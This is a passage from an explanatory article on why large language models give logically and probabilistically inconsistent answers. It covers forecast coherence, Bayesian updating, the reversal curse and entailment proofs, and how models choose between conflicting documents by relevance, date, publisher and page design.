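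Their measure of incoherence, by contrast, varied about a hundredfold. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the average guaranteed profit was 0.002, so on a typical stock-day, moving each of its 14 probabilities by at most about 0.2 percentage points would make them coherent. For Mistral Small 3.2, the figure was 20 percentage points. This range helps explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasts on prediction markets, reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events correctly. The best models do so almost perfectly on simple questions.

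Models' probabilities become less coherent when the questions or prompts get more complicated. Adding questions about two stocks at once raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. Its answers also became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar gave it the sensible advice to count how often past returns fell in each range and start from those proportions, but they became more coherent when the researchers supplied the proportions.

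In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found much larger gaps in a forecasting system that used GPT-5.1 with web search. They tested it on questions from ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions with known resolution dates. For pairs made up of a question and its negation, the average squared error was 0.047, which corresponds to two probabilities whose sum differs from 1 by about 22 percentage points. The system researches each question separately, so it may answer a question and its negation from different evidence.

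Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them more coherent, but saw no reliable gain in accuracy. So even if incoherence goes with inaccuracy, correcting the first may not reduce the second. An example shows why. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that an event will happen and 0.55 that it won't. Changing these to 0.525 and 0.475 lowers the total squared error over the two questions by 0.011, whether or not the event happens. But a user usually cares about only one of the questions. If the event does happen, the squared error on the first question rises from 0.16 to 0.23, because the original 0.60 was closer to the truth.

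Yuan and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-5.1. Replacing its forecasts with the nearest coherent ones improved the Brier score by 2.8%, less than the 6.6% they got by averaging ten runs of the same question. The gain reached 9.3% when they trained a second model to revise each forecast after reading the reasoning behind all the related ones, but fell to 2.7% without the reasoning. A contradiction is therefore a useful sign that a group of forecasts contains an error, but finding the error takes evidence beyond the probabilities.

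Training for accuracy doesn't fix every kind of inconsistency either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied Paleka's checks to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. Violations of the conjunction rule fell by 75%, but violations of the negation rule, the simplest rule, rose by 46%.

### Changing a probability when evidence arrives

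So far the probabilities all belong to one moment. Bayes' rule also fixes how a probability should change. The probability before some evidence $E$ arrives is the prior, and the one afterwards is the posterior. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having diabetes, and thinks a certain test result has an 80% chance of appearing in people with diabetes and a 20% chance in people without it. If the result appears, the posterior should be

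$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

A model that then said 90% would be contradicting its own earlier estimates.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, ran this test on seven models with 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset. They randomly divided each patient's measurements, such as age, weight and blood glucose, into two groups. After showing the model the first group, they asked it to reply "T" if the profile counted as diabetic and "F" if not, and took the probability it assigned to "T" as the prior. Then they revealed the other measurements in the same conversation and measured the posterior the same way. They also asked the model how likely the new measurements would be if the patient had diabetes and if not, to calculate what the posterior should have been.

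The stated and calculated posteriors often disagreed badly. The average squared gap ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pal and colleagues summarise this as an average difference of up to 30%, but elsewhere take the square root of 0.25 and describe a mismatch of about 50%. Both figures can be right, but only if the two probabilities nearly agreed for most patients and were almost opposite for the rest. The probabilities of single tokens often lie close to 0 or 1, which would produce that pattern.

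The calculated posterior is only as accurate as the likelihoods used to compute it. The probability of seeing one exact set of measurements is an odd thing to estimate, so part of the gap may come from bad likelihoods rather than bad updating. Another result avoids this problem because it compares the stated probabilities with the real diagnoses. For every model except GPT-4o, the stated posterior predicted the diagnosis less well than the prior, even though the model had more information about the patient by then.

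### Betting against a stated belief

Pal and colleagues then tested whether models act on the probabilities they give. They asked models for probabilities on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had opened after the models' training data ended. In a separate prompt, they showed the model the market's probability, told it to form its own estimate, and asked it to bet some of an imaginary $100. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should buy "yes" if the market price is 45%.

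Each model bet on the side favoured by its own stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. Under one of the two betting goals, most models would have come closer to the best bet by not betting. Difficulty with the arithmetic of betting doesn't explain this for the stronger models, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed perfect bets on whether a fair coin would land heads.

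The models, however, gave their probabilities without seeing the market price and placed their bets after seeing it. Someone who learns that the market price is 45% may sensibly lower an estimate of 60%, but moving part of the way towards the price would shrink the bet without reversing it. A fresh estimate could fall on the other side of the price, particularly if the first was close to it. The model would then have changed its belief between the two answers and bet correctly on the second belief. But random differences between two estimates should leave the bet on the right side at least half the time, so the GPT models' results need some further explanation. Their bets were also fairly stable, with a correlation of about 85% to 90% between each model's choices of side under the two betting goals.

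### Beliefs in a growing conversation

A chat assistant's context grows with every turn, and a reasoning model's context grows as it writes out its reasoning before answering. Anyone who reads that reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer must assume that the model's beliefs change in step with what it writes. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) test this assumption in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* by comparing a model's beliefs before and after extending its context.

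Tsujimura and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct, so knowledge can't determine the model's choice. They then test whether the model's later beliefs fit the option it picked. They avoid questions with known answers because a model that answers correctly both times will look consistent even if its first answer has no effect on its second. A weaker model may make two separate mistakes, which are hard to tell apart from a single change in belief.

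Size alone did not make models more consistent. Continued pretraining on code and mathematics made them more consistent, which suggests that the choice of training text matters even when the training method stays the same, but these models also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that keeping a belief stable and producing text that looks consistent are not necessarily linked.

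### Is a stated probability a belief?

All these tests treat a number taken from a model as its degree of confidence, but the model may have a coherent estimate that the question fails to bring out. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that their measure applies to a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs. Pal and colleagues also say that poor measurement may have caused some of the inconsistencies they found.

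Researchers commonly measure the probability a model assigns to a claim in one of three ways. They can ask the model to state a percentage. They can read the probability it assigns to a token such as "T" or "Yes", which requires access to the model's token probabilities and gives it no chance to reason before answering. Or they can ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the model gives the same answer, which takes many runs (Pal and colleagues used 100) and measures agreement between runs more directly than confidence in the claim.

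The choice of how to measure a model's confidence can reverse a conclusion. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models kept those answers. A model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. A score of +1 means that it always does so, and −1 means the exact opposite. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of short factual questions, the score was 0.64 when confidence was measured by repetition and −0.89 when it was measured by token probability. Neither method was better in general, since averaged over four sets of questions, repetition gave the higher score for Llama but token probability gave the higher score for Gemma 2 9B.

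*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that coherence also depends on wording. Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were close to coherent when the question format stayed the same, but bets across different formats, or between a claim and its negation, could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. After training for coherence, the 7-billion-parameter model was almost certain about most items. Some of its apparent coherence was therefore easy to achieve, because a model that gives probabilities near 0 and 1 can be coherent even if its confidence doesn't mean much.

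*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) works around the problem by inferring a model's beliefs from its actions in decisions that depend on an unknown yes-or-no fact, then comparing them with other measures of belief. Probabilities stated in words were relatively good measures, especially for the most capable models. This is more encouraging than the betting results, and it suggests that a mismatch on one task isn't enough reason to dismiss stated probabilities altogether. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* instead gives conditions on diagnosis problems under which the probabilities a model reports cannot be its true beliefs.

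*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision-maker can genuinely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. People often do, and Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models deviate from the rules in similar ways. When they asked models for the same probability repeatedly, the answers varied most in the middle of the scale and least near 0 and 1, as human answers do. They link this pattern to a theory that people estimate a probability from a few mental samples, so a sound but noisy process can produce incoherent answers.

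Fluri and colleagues asked the older models the identical question four times and found that random variation explained less than 20% of the strong violations they had seen between paraphrases. Whatever a model's weights contain, a person who is given 60% for an event and 55% for its negation still has to decide which number to use.

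## Why predicting text does not enforce consistency

There are three arguments that next-token prediction causes models to contradict themselves: the training text comes from many authors, who disagree; training teaches a model what the text states, but not what follows from it; and training never compares one answer with another. On the other side, a mathematical proof shows that a perfect text predictor would learn which statements follow from which, and experiments have tested how much of this real models learn.

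### Consistent authors, inconsistent majorities

Suppose a model learns about a drug from three authors. Let $p$ be the claim that the drug works and $q$ the claim that it is safe. Each author's views are consistent:

| | $p$: it works | $q$: it is safe | $p$ and $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Author 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Share who say yes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

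Anyone who followed the majority on each question would conclude that the drug works, that it is safe, and that it is not both. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine votes and opinions, call this a discursive dilemma.

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, argue that language models have the same problem. Training pushes a model to match its training text, so the probability it assigns to a statement should end up near the share of authors who present that statement as true. This is in effect a separate vote on every statement, so the model can contradict itself even if none of those authors ever did.

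The probabilities in the last row of the table are coherent, though. When $p$ and $q$ each have probability 2/3, the conjunction rule allows any probability from 1/3 to 2/3 for "$p$ and $q$". Averaging coherent probabilities always gives coherent probabilities, because we can read each average as the chance that a randomly chosen author agrees.

The contradiction arises when software turns the probabilities into answers. If it always picks the most likely answer, the model answers yes, yes and no. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, and the user asks each question in a new conversation, the three answers conflict 48% of the time (13 in 27). A model that chose one author at random and answered all three questions as that author would never contradict itself, but the choice doesn't carry over from one conversation to the next.

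Wording can make the probabilities themselves incoherent. A good text predictor uses the phrasing of a question to infer who is likely to be writing. Suppose the question about $p$ contains a phrase that only authors 1 and 2 use, the question about $q$ contains one that only authors 1 and 3 use, and the question about "$p$ and $q$" contains one that only authors 2 and 3 use. The model should then give $p$ and $q$ a probability of 1 each and "$p$ and $q$" a probability of 0. Each probability correctly predicts what those writers would say, but together they break the conjunction rule. Dragonevskiy's small models were close to coherent within one question format and less so across formats, which fits this explanation but also fits others.

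The dilemma can't account for every kind of contradiction. Majority votes on separate statements can conflict only if the statements include a group of three or more that can't all be true, though the rest could be if any one were dropped. The claims $p$, $q$ and "not both" form such a group. Majority voting can't accept both a claim and its negation, because if most authors accept the claim, only a minority can accept its negation. So voting alone doesn't explain the failures to handle a single "not" that Kim and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues found.

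### Testing the dilemma on artificial authors

Betz and Richardson tested their idea on text they generated themselves. They simulated 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors, each with a consistent ranking of some or all of 200 items, which they suggest thinking of as tennis players ranked by height. The simulated authors wrote short texts in an artificial language, with sentences equivalent to "Player 2 is taller than player 1", and often drew a conclusion from two earlier sentences. For each group, Betz and Richardson trained a new model on 100,000 of these texts to fill in masked words and continue passages. They then hid the relation in a sentence such as "Player 2 is ___ than player 1" and recorded the probability the model gave to "taller".

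When more than two-thirds of the authors could express a view on a statement, the probabilities were close to the vote shares. The average squared gap was 0.010 to 0.024, or a typical difference of 10 to 15 percentage points. On statements that no author could express, where the vote share counts as 50%, the typical difference was at least 34 points. Some of that difference may come from sound inference, because in half the groups, authors never compared players who were far apart in their rankings, but the answer still followed from comparisons they did write down.

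The models also violated up to one in five of the transitivity constraints, which cover sets of three statements such as "1 is taller than 2", "2 is taller than 3" and "3 is taller than 1". Models whose authors' vote shares broke more of these constraints tended to break more themselves, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude, "for lack of an alternative explanation", that the models' way of combining judgements caused the inconsistency. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models, so other causes could matter a great deal.

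Their measure is also stricter than the rules of probability. It counts a violation if the two lowest of the three probabilities add up to more than 1, as in one of their examples, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. But at most two of the three statements can be true, so coherent probabilities can add up to as much as 2, as these do. They would result if half the writers rejected only the first statement, 30% only the second and 20% only the third. The one-in-five figure therefore includes harmless averages of differing opinions and doesn't measure how often the models' probabilities were incoherent.

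### Consequences that the text leaves out

The argument about missing consequences would apply even if there were only one author. Take the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", and write $A$ for the name and $B$ for the description. Leaving out the word "was", the sentence adds this to the loss:

$$-\log P(A) - \log P(B \mid A)$$

Training lowers the loss by raising these two probabilities. $P(A \mid B)$, the probability of the name when the description comes first, doesn't appear in the loss unless some other sentence puts the description before the name. Bayes' rule doesn't help, because it links $P(A \mid B)$ and $P(B \mid A)$ when $A$ and $B$ are claims. In the loss they are pieces of text in a particular order, and "$A$ was $B$" and "$B$ was $A$" are different strings, each with its own probability.

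Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that learning a fact in one order did not improve a model's predictions in the other order, even though the same weights produce both. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always put the name first, and another always put the description first. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. The training data also included a third set of facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

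| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when it reverses the order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Strict marking partly explains the 50%, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name, but it does not explain the zeros. Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same training data and found no detectable difference, so the model was not close to the right answer. The result was the same with larger models, other training settings, a much bigger dataset, and Llama, a model family from Meta.

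A second experiment used instructions instead of facts. Llama models trained on sentences of the form "Answer this question with this answer" gave the right answer to more than 80% of new questions. When the training sentences put the answer before the question, the models got less than 7% right.

For real people the evidence is less direct. GPT-4 named 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent's name from each of these pairs, it named the celebrity 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in GPT-4's training text, and post-training may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. But base models from the Llama family showed the same imbalance, so post-training is not the whole explanation.

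GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in its context, but training on a sentence doesn't make that inference and store the result. Users see this when an assistant reasons correctly about a document they paste in but fails to connect two facts it learned separately in training.

A model can fail to reverse a fact without contradicting itself. If it says it doesn't know who directed "A Journey Through Time", its beliefs are incomplete, but they can all be true together. It contradicts itself when it guesses and names someone other than Daphne Barrington. The confident guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe can therefore turn gaps in knowledge into inconsistencies.

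### Training text in both directions

The training objective seems to be part of the cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text. On facts given with the name first, GLM got about 80% of the reversed questions right and Llama got none. The two models also differ in other ways, but a new fine-tuning method called BICO raised Llama's score by about 70 points, which is better evidence that the training method matters.

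Researchers can also keep next-token prediction and change the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, used every training passage twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. A sentence about Tom Cruise's mother would also appear with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" at the start and "Tom Cruise" at the end. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computing. Golovneva and colleagues point out that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will never appear in both orders.

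Reading text backwards gives a model only one kind of consequence. It doesn't help the model combine facts from different documents. The small models in Kassner's thesis also struggled to do this, even though they had learned by filling in gaps. Deductive Closure Training applies the same approach more widely by training a model on consequences it has written itself.

The reversal curse is also a failure of prediction. Berglund and colleagues note that people often state a fact in both orders, so a text that contains "$A$ is $B$" makes "$B$ is $A$" more likely to appear elsewhere. A perfect predictor would raise the probability of both statements. The models they tested did not, so the results are evidence about how these models learn, not proof that the goal of next-token prediction causes the failure.

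### Answers that training never compares

Finally, training does not penalize contradictions, since the loss has no term for agreement between separate answers. Removing a contradiction can even increase the loss, because a model that contradicts itself may better predict what authors write. Suppose many authors answer whether the drug both works and is safe, and a third of them say yes. The average loss per answer is lowest, at 0.637, when the model gives "yes" a probability of 1/3. Raising that probability to 1/2, where yes becomes as likely as no, increases the loss to 0.693. Raising it to 2/3, to match the answers about $p$ and $q$, increases the loss to 0.868.

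The loss also barely measures how a model handles questions that people rarely ask. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, observe that a model can predict text well on average and still badly misjudge the probability of very unlikely text. For example, few documents ask whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet, so a base model could handle such questions badly and still predict its training text almost as well.

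Models can still avoid contradictions without being penalized for them. Two questions that draw on the same stored fact will tend to get matching answers, even if the model never compares them. Learning more truths also reduces the opportunities for contradiction. And a general rule may take up less of a model's capacity than a long list of unrelated answers. Researchers have examined this possibility by training models on correct and false solutions together.

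Training does penalise some contradictions within a single document. A writer who has just said she has two cats is unlikely to then say she has none, so a model that assigns a high probability to that continuation will have a higher loss.

### A proof that logic leaves traces in text

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen turned this observation into a proof about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. They began with writers who choose at random, with equal chances, among all the sentences they believe. For such writers, sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$ exactly when

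$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

where $p(xy)$ is the probability that a text begins with $x$ followed by $y$.

A tiny language with three sentences shows why: "John has at least two cats" ($x$), "John has a cat" ($y$) and "John has fewer than two cats". A third of writers think John has no cat, a third think he has one, and a third think he has two. Writers in the last group believe $x$ and $y$, so each of them writes $x$ then $y$ with probability 1/4, and $x$ twice with probability 1/4. Nobody else writes $x$. Both texts therefore have a probability of 1/12, and $x$ entails $y$. In the other direction, the probabilities differ. The text $y$ then $x$ has a probability of 1/12, but $y$ twice has a probability of 1/6, because writers who think John has one cat also produce it.

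The general proof works in the same way. Let $x(w)$ be 1 if $x$ is true according to a writer's beliefs $w$ and 0 if not, and let $n(w)$ be the number of sentences the writer believes. Then

$$p(xx) - p(xy) = \sum_w P(w)\,\frac{x(w)\,(1 - y(w))}{n(w)^2}$$

Only writers who accept $x$ and reject $y$ contribute to this sum, and their contributions are all positive. So the difference is zero only if there are no such writers. The proof assumes that every logically possible set of beliefs is held by some writer, so if no writer accepts $x$ and rejects $y$, that combination is logically impossible.

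People don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen extended the proof to writers who try to be informative and brief. They call them Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. For these, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the text stops there. If $x$ entails $y$, then adding $y$ after $x$ tells the reader nothing new, just as repeating $y$ tells the reader nothing new. An informative writer avoids both to the same degree.

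For the proof to hold, the writers only have to believe what they write. They may disagree with one another and may be wrong about the world, so the proof is compatible with the argument about many authors. It shows that a perfect predictor's probabilities contain the information about which sentences follow from which, but not that the predictor's answers to separate questions will agree.

A perfect predictor of the three drug authors' texts would answer yes to $p$, yes to $q$ and no to "$p$ and $q$" if each question came in a new conversation. In a single conversation, after a yes to $p$ and a yes to $q$, the writer can only be author 1, so the predictor would answer yes to "$p$ and $q$". Its knowledge of logic is the same in both cases, but its answers are consistent only when the questions share a conversation.

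### From a perfect predictor to real ones

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated that recovering entailment between four-word sentences simply by counting would require about $10^{10}$ sentences of text, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require $10^{17}$, or ten million times as much. A model can generalise to sentences it hasn't seen, as a simple statistical model did on text from simulated Gricean speakers with seven possible utterances. But they doubted that the neural models of 2022 could do this for natural language, because the formula for entailment depends on $p(yy)$, the probability that a writer says the same thing twice. Such repetition is unlikely, and the loss barely penalises a model for misjudging the probability of unlikely text.

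According to a later correction to the proof, the two sides of the equation can also be equal when $y$ very nearly contradicts $x$, so a test based on the equation could misclassify a near contradiction as an entailment. The researchers expect such cases to be rare.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that the test was partly successful. It used probabilities from models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 to calculate the score for sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The score separated entailed from non-entailed pairs well above chance, and models that were better at predicting text usually did better. During the training of another model, Pythia-12B, results on three of the datasets rose sharply after about a billion tokens. Several of the models tested were base models, so post-training can't explain the whole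 effect.

However, the score's relationship to entailment was the reverse of what the proof predicts. Entailed sentences should have had unusually low probabilities, but the models gave them unusually high ones. Merrill and colleagues think this is because of how people write. They searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that followed from the five before them, and after checking by hand found that these made up between 0.24% and 1.88% of the total. By their estimate, writers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one in 20,000. Real writers repeat themselves for emphasis, sum up what they have said and spell out the conclusions of arguments. For example, a Wikipedia passage rules out one classification of the extinct animal *Glaucosaurus* and then states the alternative.

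Learning logic can help a text predictor with passages like this, since a model that can draw the conclusion will predict the last sentence better. But the reversed result supports the proof less than a success in the expected direction would have. The original direction worked better for sentences with "and" and "or", so applying the test to a new kind of sentence would require labelled examples to show which direction to use. Entailed sentences also tend to share words and subject matter with the sentences before them, which could make them more likely even under a model that knew no logic. The team compared the score with one based on sentence length, but this comparison doesn't account for shared words.

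### Consistency from self-written text

Betz and Richardson's 2023 paper *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* supports the opposing case in a different way. They trained models on 60 new collections of text in their language of rankings, each written by 15 simulated authors, and tested whether the models' probabilities obeyed the rules of probability as well as those of logic.

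Pretraining alone did not make the models consistent. Some broke more than 15% of the transitivity constraints, although this study also used a constraint stricter than coherence, which the averages from the drug example (2/3, 2/3 and 1/3) would break. The clearer failures were that the models did badly on a form of Bayes' rule and that their probabilities changed when the researchers swapped the order of sentences in the context.

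The models did satisfy the negation rule, as their probabilities for a statement and its opposite added up to 1. This was nearly automatic, because the probabilities of all the ways to fill a blank must add up to 1. The researchers had hidden the relation in a sentence and measured the probabilities of "taller" and "shorter" for the same blank. Chat products contradict themselves in a different setting, when they are asked two separate questions.

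The researchers then trained each model further on text it wrote itself. The model continued statements it considered highly probable. A program kept the passages the model scored highest, and the model trained on sentences from these, mixed with some of the original text. The process used no logic checker. After 300 rounds, the models broke fewer transitivity constraints and came much closer to obeying Bayes' rule. In the 2022 study, the same kind of training had reduced violations from roughly 15% to under 4% for groups of 15 authors with very different views and a limited range of comparisons. More training on the original text brought no comparable gain.

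Self-training also helped the models absorb new information. When the researchers introduced a statement that contradicted something all the authors believed, models that kept writing and training on their own text adjusted related beliefs and stayed about as consistent as before. Models trained on the new statement alone, or on the statement and a list of their old beliefs, became much less consistent.

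These results show that training a model to predict text can make it more consistent, without anyone programming in the rules of logic. They give less support to the idea that ordinary pretraining does this, because the improvement came from a procedure the researchers designed, which relied on patterns of argument that their simulated authors used constantly. Merrill and colleagues' search suggests that explicit conclusions are much rarer in human writing. The models also learned partly by filling in masked words, as Kassner's did, so they are not a pure test of next-token prediction.

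### What holds for real corpora

The arguments establish that predicting the next token of text written by people does not require consistent answers, but this training may still teach a model some logic, as Merrill and colleagues' results on base models suggest. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that it is unknown how often disagreement between authors causes contradictions in real models. In their experiments, inconsistency was worse when authors' views were more diverse. If the same holds for real models, they should contradict themselves more about disputed matters, such as the side effects of a drug, than about capital cities.

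Many of the contradictions in the tests described earlier need another explanation. When GPT-5.4-mini fails on the contrapositive of a rule about rain and wet ground, the question contains every premise, so the failure can't be explained by authors' differing beliefs about rain or by a consequence missing from the training text. The rarity of such questions may contribute, but GPT-5.4-mini has also gone through post-training, and none of these arguments address its effects.

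Better prediction should reduce the reversal curse, because a fact stated in one order is more likely to appear in the other. It won't remove contradictions that come from disagreement in the training text, because those answers already match what people wrote. To remove them, a developer has to change how the model chooses its answers or train it to do something other than reproduce the range of opinion in its training text.

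## How models choose between conflicting documents

Source-quality judgement matters most when documents disagree. To test it, researchers give a model two documents that answer a question differently, then ask it that question. They then change only one credibility cue, such as the publisher's name, and ask again. If the model's answers change with the cue over many questions, the cue influenced them. Careful experimenters also run each test with the documents in the opposite order, because order alone can change an answer, as it did for GPT-4o on Zhang and colleagues' health questions.

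Many of these experiments use invented facts, about people who don't exist for example, so a model can't check the documents against its stored knowledge. On a real question, such as whether statins cause memory loss, it may just pick the page that agrees with what it already knows. The drawback is that invented facts also prevent the model from distrusting a page because it contains claims known to be false, which is often a good reason for readers to distrust a source.

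### Relevance and signs of reliability

For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built a dataset called ConflictingQA from real web pages. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes/no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. From each page they kept the passage most relevant to the question, without the page's address or date. The version for Llama 2 has 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

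Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, each had to answer questions using only a pair of passages, one supporting "yes" and the other supporting "no". A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supports.

Wan and colleagues then had one of the five models, Claude Instant, edit the "yes" passages, and measured how the win rates changed. For comparison, they also added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, which should make little difference. Adding scientific references or extra information, or making the style more objective or technical, had no effect or lowered the win rate. The win rate rose substantially when they began a passage by stating which question it was about, or filled it with keywords from the question. Among the unedited passages, those that resembled the question more closely also won more often, except with GPT-4.

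They concluded that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people consider important. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. When Claude Instant adds a reference to a passage, the passage looks better supported but its claim is no more likely to be true, so a model that ignores the reference isn't necessarily making a mistake. It is harder to defend a model that changes its answer because a passage states its topic.

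Some of the documents presented as conflicting don't contradict each other. For the question of whether coral snakes live in Africa, the "yes" passage says that Old World coral snakes do, and the "no" passage describes where coral snakes live in the United States. Both passages can be true, but the models had to choose yes or no.

### Dates, publishers and page design

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, tested the effect of information that Wan and colleagues had left out. They collected 125 questions about invented things, such as whether the "PantheraX genome project" had edited leopards' genes to prevent a disease, and had GPT-4 write a "yes" page and a "no" page for each. They labelled the pages with different dates or publishers, asked the question, then swapped the labels and asked again.

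Dates had a large effect. When GPT-4 Turbo was told the current date and asked for a one-word answer, it said no to 92.8% of the questions if the "no" page was dated 2024 and the "yes" page 2020, and to 20.0% if the dates were swapped. Favouring the newer page can be sensible, since it may report something that happened after the older one was written.

Publishers mattered much less. GPT-4 Turbo answered no to 83.2% of the questions when the "no" page had a Wikipedia address and the "yes" page had one from WordPress, a blogging platform. That fell to 74.4% when Chiang and Lee swapped the addresses. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the same swap raised the share from 73.6% to 82.4%. When the models explained their answers, swapping the publishers had no significant effect on any model. The results were similar for CNN and NaturalNews, a site known for fake news. Yet the models chose Wikipedia over WordPress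 when asked directly which was more trustworthy.

Page design strongly affected the Claude 3 models' answers when they saw only screenshots. Claude 3 Haiku answered no 79.2% of the time when the "no" page was properly formatted and the "yes" page was bare text, and 10.4% of the time with the designs swapped. The cause may be poor reading of screenshots rather than greater trust in the better-looking page. In its explanations, Haiku never mentioned the design, but it misread the plain page or attributed the other page's statements to it.

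### A ranking of sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that models responded more clearly to a document's publisher. They tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. All were instruction-tuned, so the study can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

The study's 7,440 conflicts concern 373 invented people, buildings, events and other things. Each conflict is a pair of tables that differ in one detail, such as Sarah Kim's date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one table and 14 August 1987 in the other. Using tables removes differences in writing style. When no sources were given, the models chose the altered details about as often as the originals.

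The sources were also invented, so none had a reputation that the models could have learned in training. They included government offices such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers, private individuals and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

Schuster and colleagues measured how far naming the sources shifted the model's answer:

$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

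Here $P(A \mid C)$ is the probability of answer $A$ when neither table has a source, and $P(A \mid C')$ is its probability when both do. If the probability of 1986 rises from 50% to 60% when the table with that date is attributed to the registry and the other to a social media user, the preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all the conflicts, with the tables in both orders.

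Every model favoured information with a source over information labelled "No source available". When both tables had sources, government came first in the overall ranking and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

Models also favoured newspapers with a large circulation and users with many followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, the newspaper preference disappeared, so the models weren't just responding to large numbers. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

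The size of the preference depends on what the source is compared with. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, had a 29.6-point preference for a government source over no source, but only a 3.4-point preference for a government source over a social media user.

The ranking hardly changed when the models could also choose "Can't be answered". Most models rarely chose it, even when neither table had a source and nothing in the context could settle the question. In that case Qwen2.5 32B gave this option an average probability of 59.4%, but the three OLMo 2 models gave it 1% or less.

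Several differences in design could explain why publishers mattered more here than in Chiang and Lee's experiment. A government registry and an anonymous user differ more in credibility than Wikipedia and a blog. The prompt told the models that the tables came from sources, and the preferences for sourced over unsourced tables weakened when Schuster and colleagues removed such hints. Their measure also detects probability shifts too small to change an answer. Finally, Chiang and Lee's pages argued for their answers, while the tables contain no arguments.

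### When counting sources makes sense

In both experiments, each side had only one document. A real search often returns several on each side. A model might then reasonably follow the majority, depending on whether the documents are independent.

Take Sarah Kim's date of birth, and suppose that the two dates are equally likely at the start and no others are possible. The registry says 1986, and one or more social media users say 1987. Assume that the registry is right 90% of the time and each user 70% of the time. If $n$ users each found out the date independently, Bayes' rule gives the odds in favour of 1986 as

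$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^n$$

Each factor compares how likely a report would be if 1986 were right with how likely it would be if 1987 were right. With one user, the odds are about 3.9 to 1, which is a probability of 79%.

Suppose instead that only the first user looked up the date, and the others copied the post without checking it. They would have repeated "1987" whether or not it was true, so each copy is equally likely under both dates. Each copy has a factor of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

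| Users who say 1987 | Probability of 1986 if all are independent | Probability of 1986 if all but one are copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 62% | 79% |
| 3 | 41% | 79% |
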